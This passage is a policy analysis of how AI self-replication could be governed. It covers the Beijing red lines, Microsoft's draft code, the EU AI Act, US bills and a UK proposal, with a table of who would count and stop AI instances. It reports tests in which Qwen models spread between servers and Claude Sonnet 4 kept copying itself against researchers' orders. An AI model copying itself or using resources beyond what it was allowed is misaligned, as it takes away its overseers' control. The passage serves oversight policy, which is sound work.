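A voluntary inspection lasts only as long as the company wants it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers regularly share evidence on their internal incidents, on whether their agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and on how much AI is speeding up their research. Clearer standards like these would make it more obvious when a company had withheld something.

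### Rules on copying

The most direct proposal is to require a person's approval for every copy. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on several "red lines" at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so it would also apply to training a successor.

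As written, the red line covers what a system can do as well as what it does. The open-weight Qwen models that spread between servers in the Palisade test have already crossed it. A rule about conduct alone would be easier to apply, but approving each copy separately would still be impractical for a business whose software adds instances whenever demand rises. A person could instead approve a maximum number in advance and decide again before it is exceeded, though they would still need an accurate count of instances.

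Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its own models requires them to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). In the Shanghai overload test, Claude Sonnet 4 kept copying itself although the researchers had forbidden it to use more resources. A model that followed Microsoft's draft would have left the service overloaded. However, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and somebody would still have to check that models follow it.

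The introduction to the EU's AI Act lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks to consider. Developers that sign the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose AI have to assess loss of control, which is one reason OpenAI has tiers for it. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, though for an open-weight model this may come too late.

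In the United States, three proposals in Congress would create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released, so the check would again apply to the model before most of its copies exist. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could at least ask how many instances were running. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, which could give companies a financial reason to track their copies. None of the three was law in early December.

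In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that the UK would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek international commitments on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents. An unauthorised copy of an AI system would be an obvious incident to disclose, though the announcement leaves the details to negotiation.

The table shows who would be best placed to count and stop instances under each approach. Most of the proposals do not assign the counting to anyone, so some entries in the middle column are inferences.

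| Approach | Who would count instances | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, from its internal logs | Anthropic's managers |
| OpenAI's monitoring rules | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff, with an automatic halt after 30 minutes |
| The Beijing red line | Whoever approves the copies | The same person, by refusing approval |
| Microsoft's draft code | Microsoft | Microsoft's staff, if the model accepts shutdown as required |
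| The EU code of practice | The developer | The developer, or the Commission by restricting the model |
| The US proposals | The developer, or evaluators placed inside it | The developer, or a federal regulator by blocking the model |
| The UK's proposed agreement | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |

Anyone counting AI instances could start with billing records. An instance on a rented server appears in the hosting company's charges, and one that uses a hosted model appears in the model provider's. Both companies already measure this use to charge for it, and identity checks could link it to a customer. An instance running on spare capacity inside a company may not noticeably increase any bill. To find it, the company would have to list the programs running on its machines and compare the list with what its staff had asked for.
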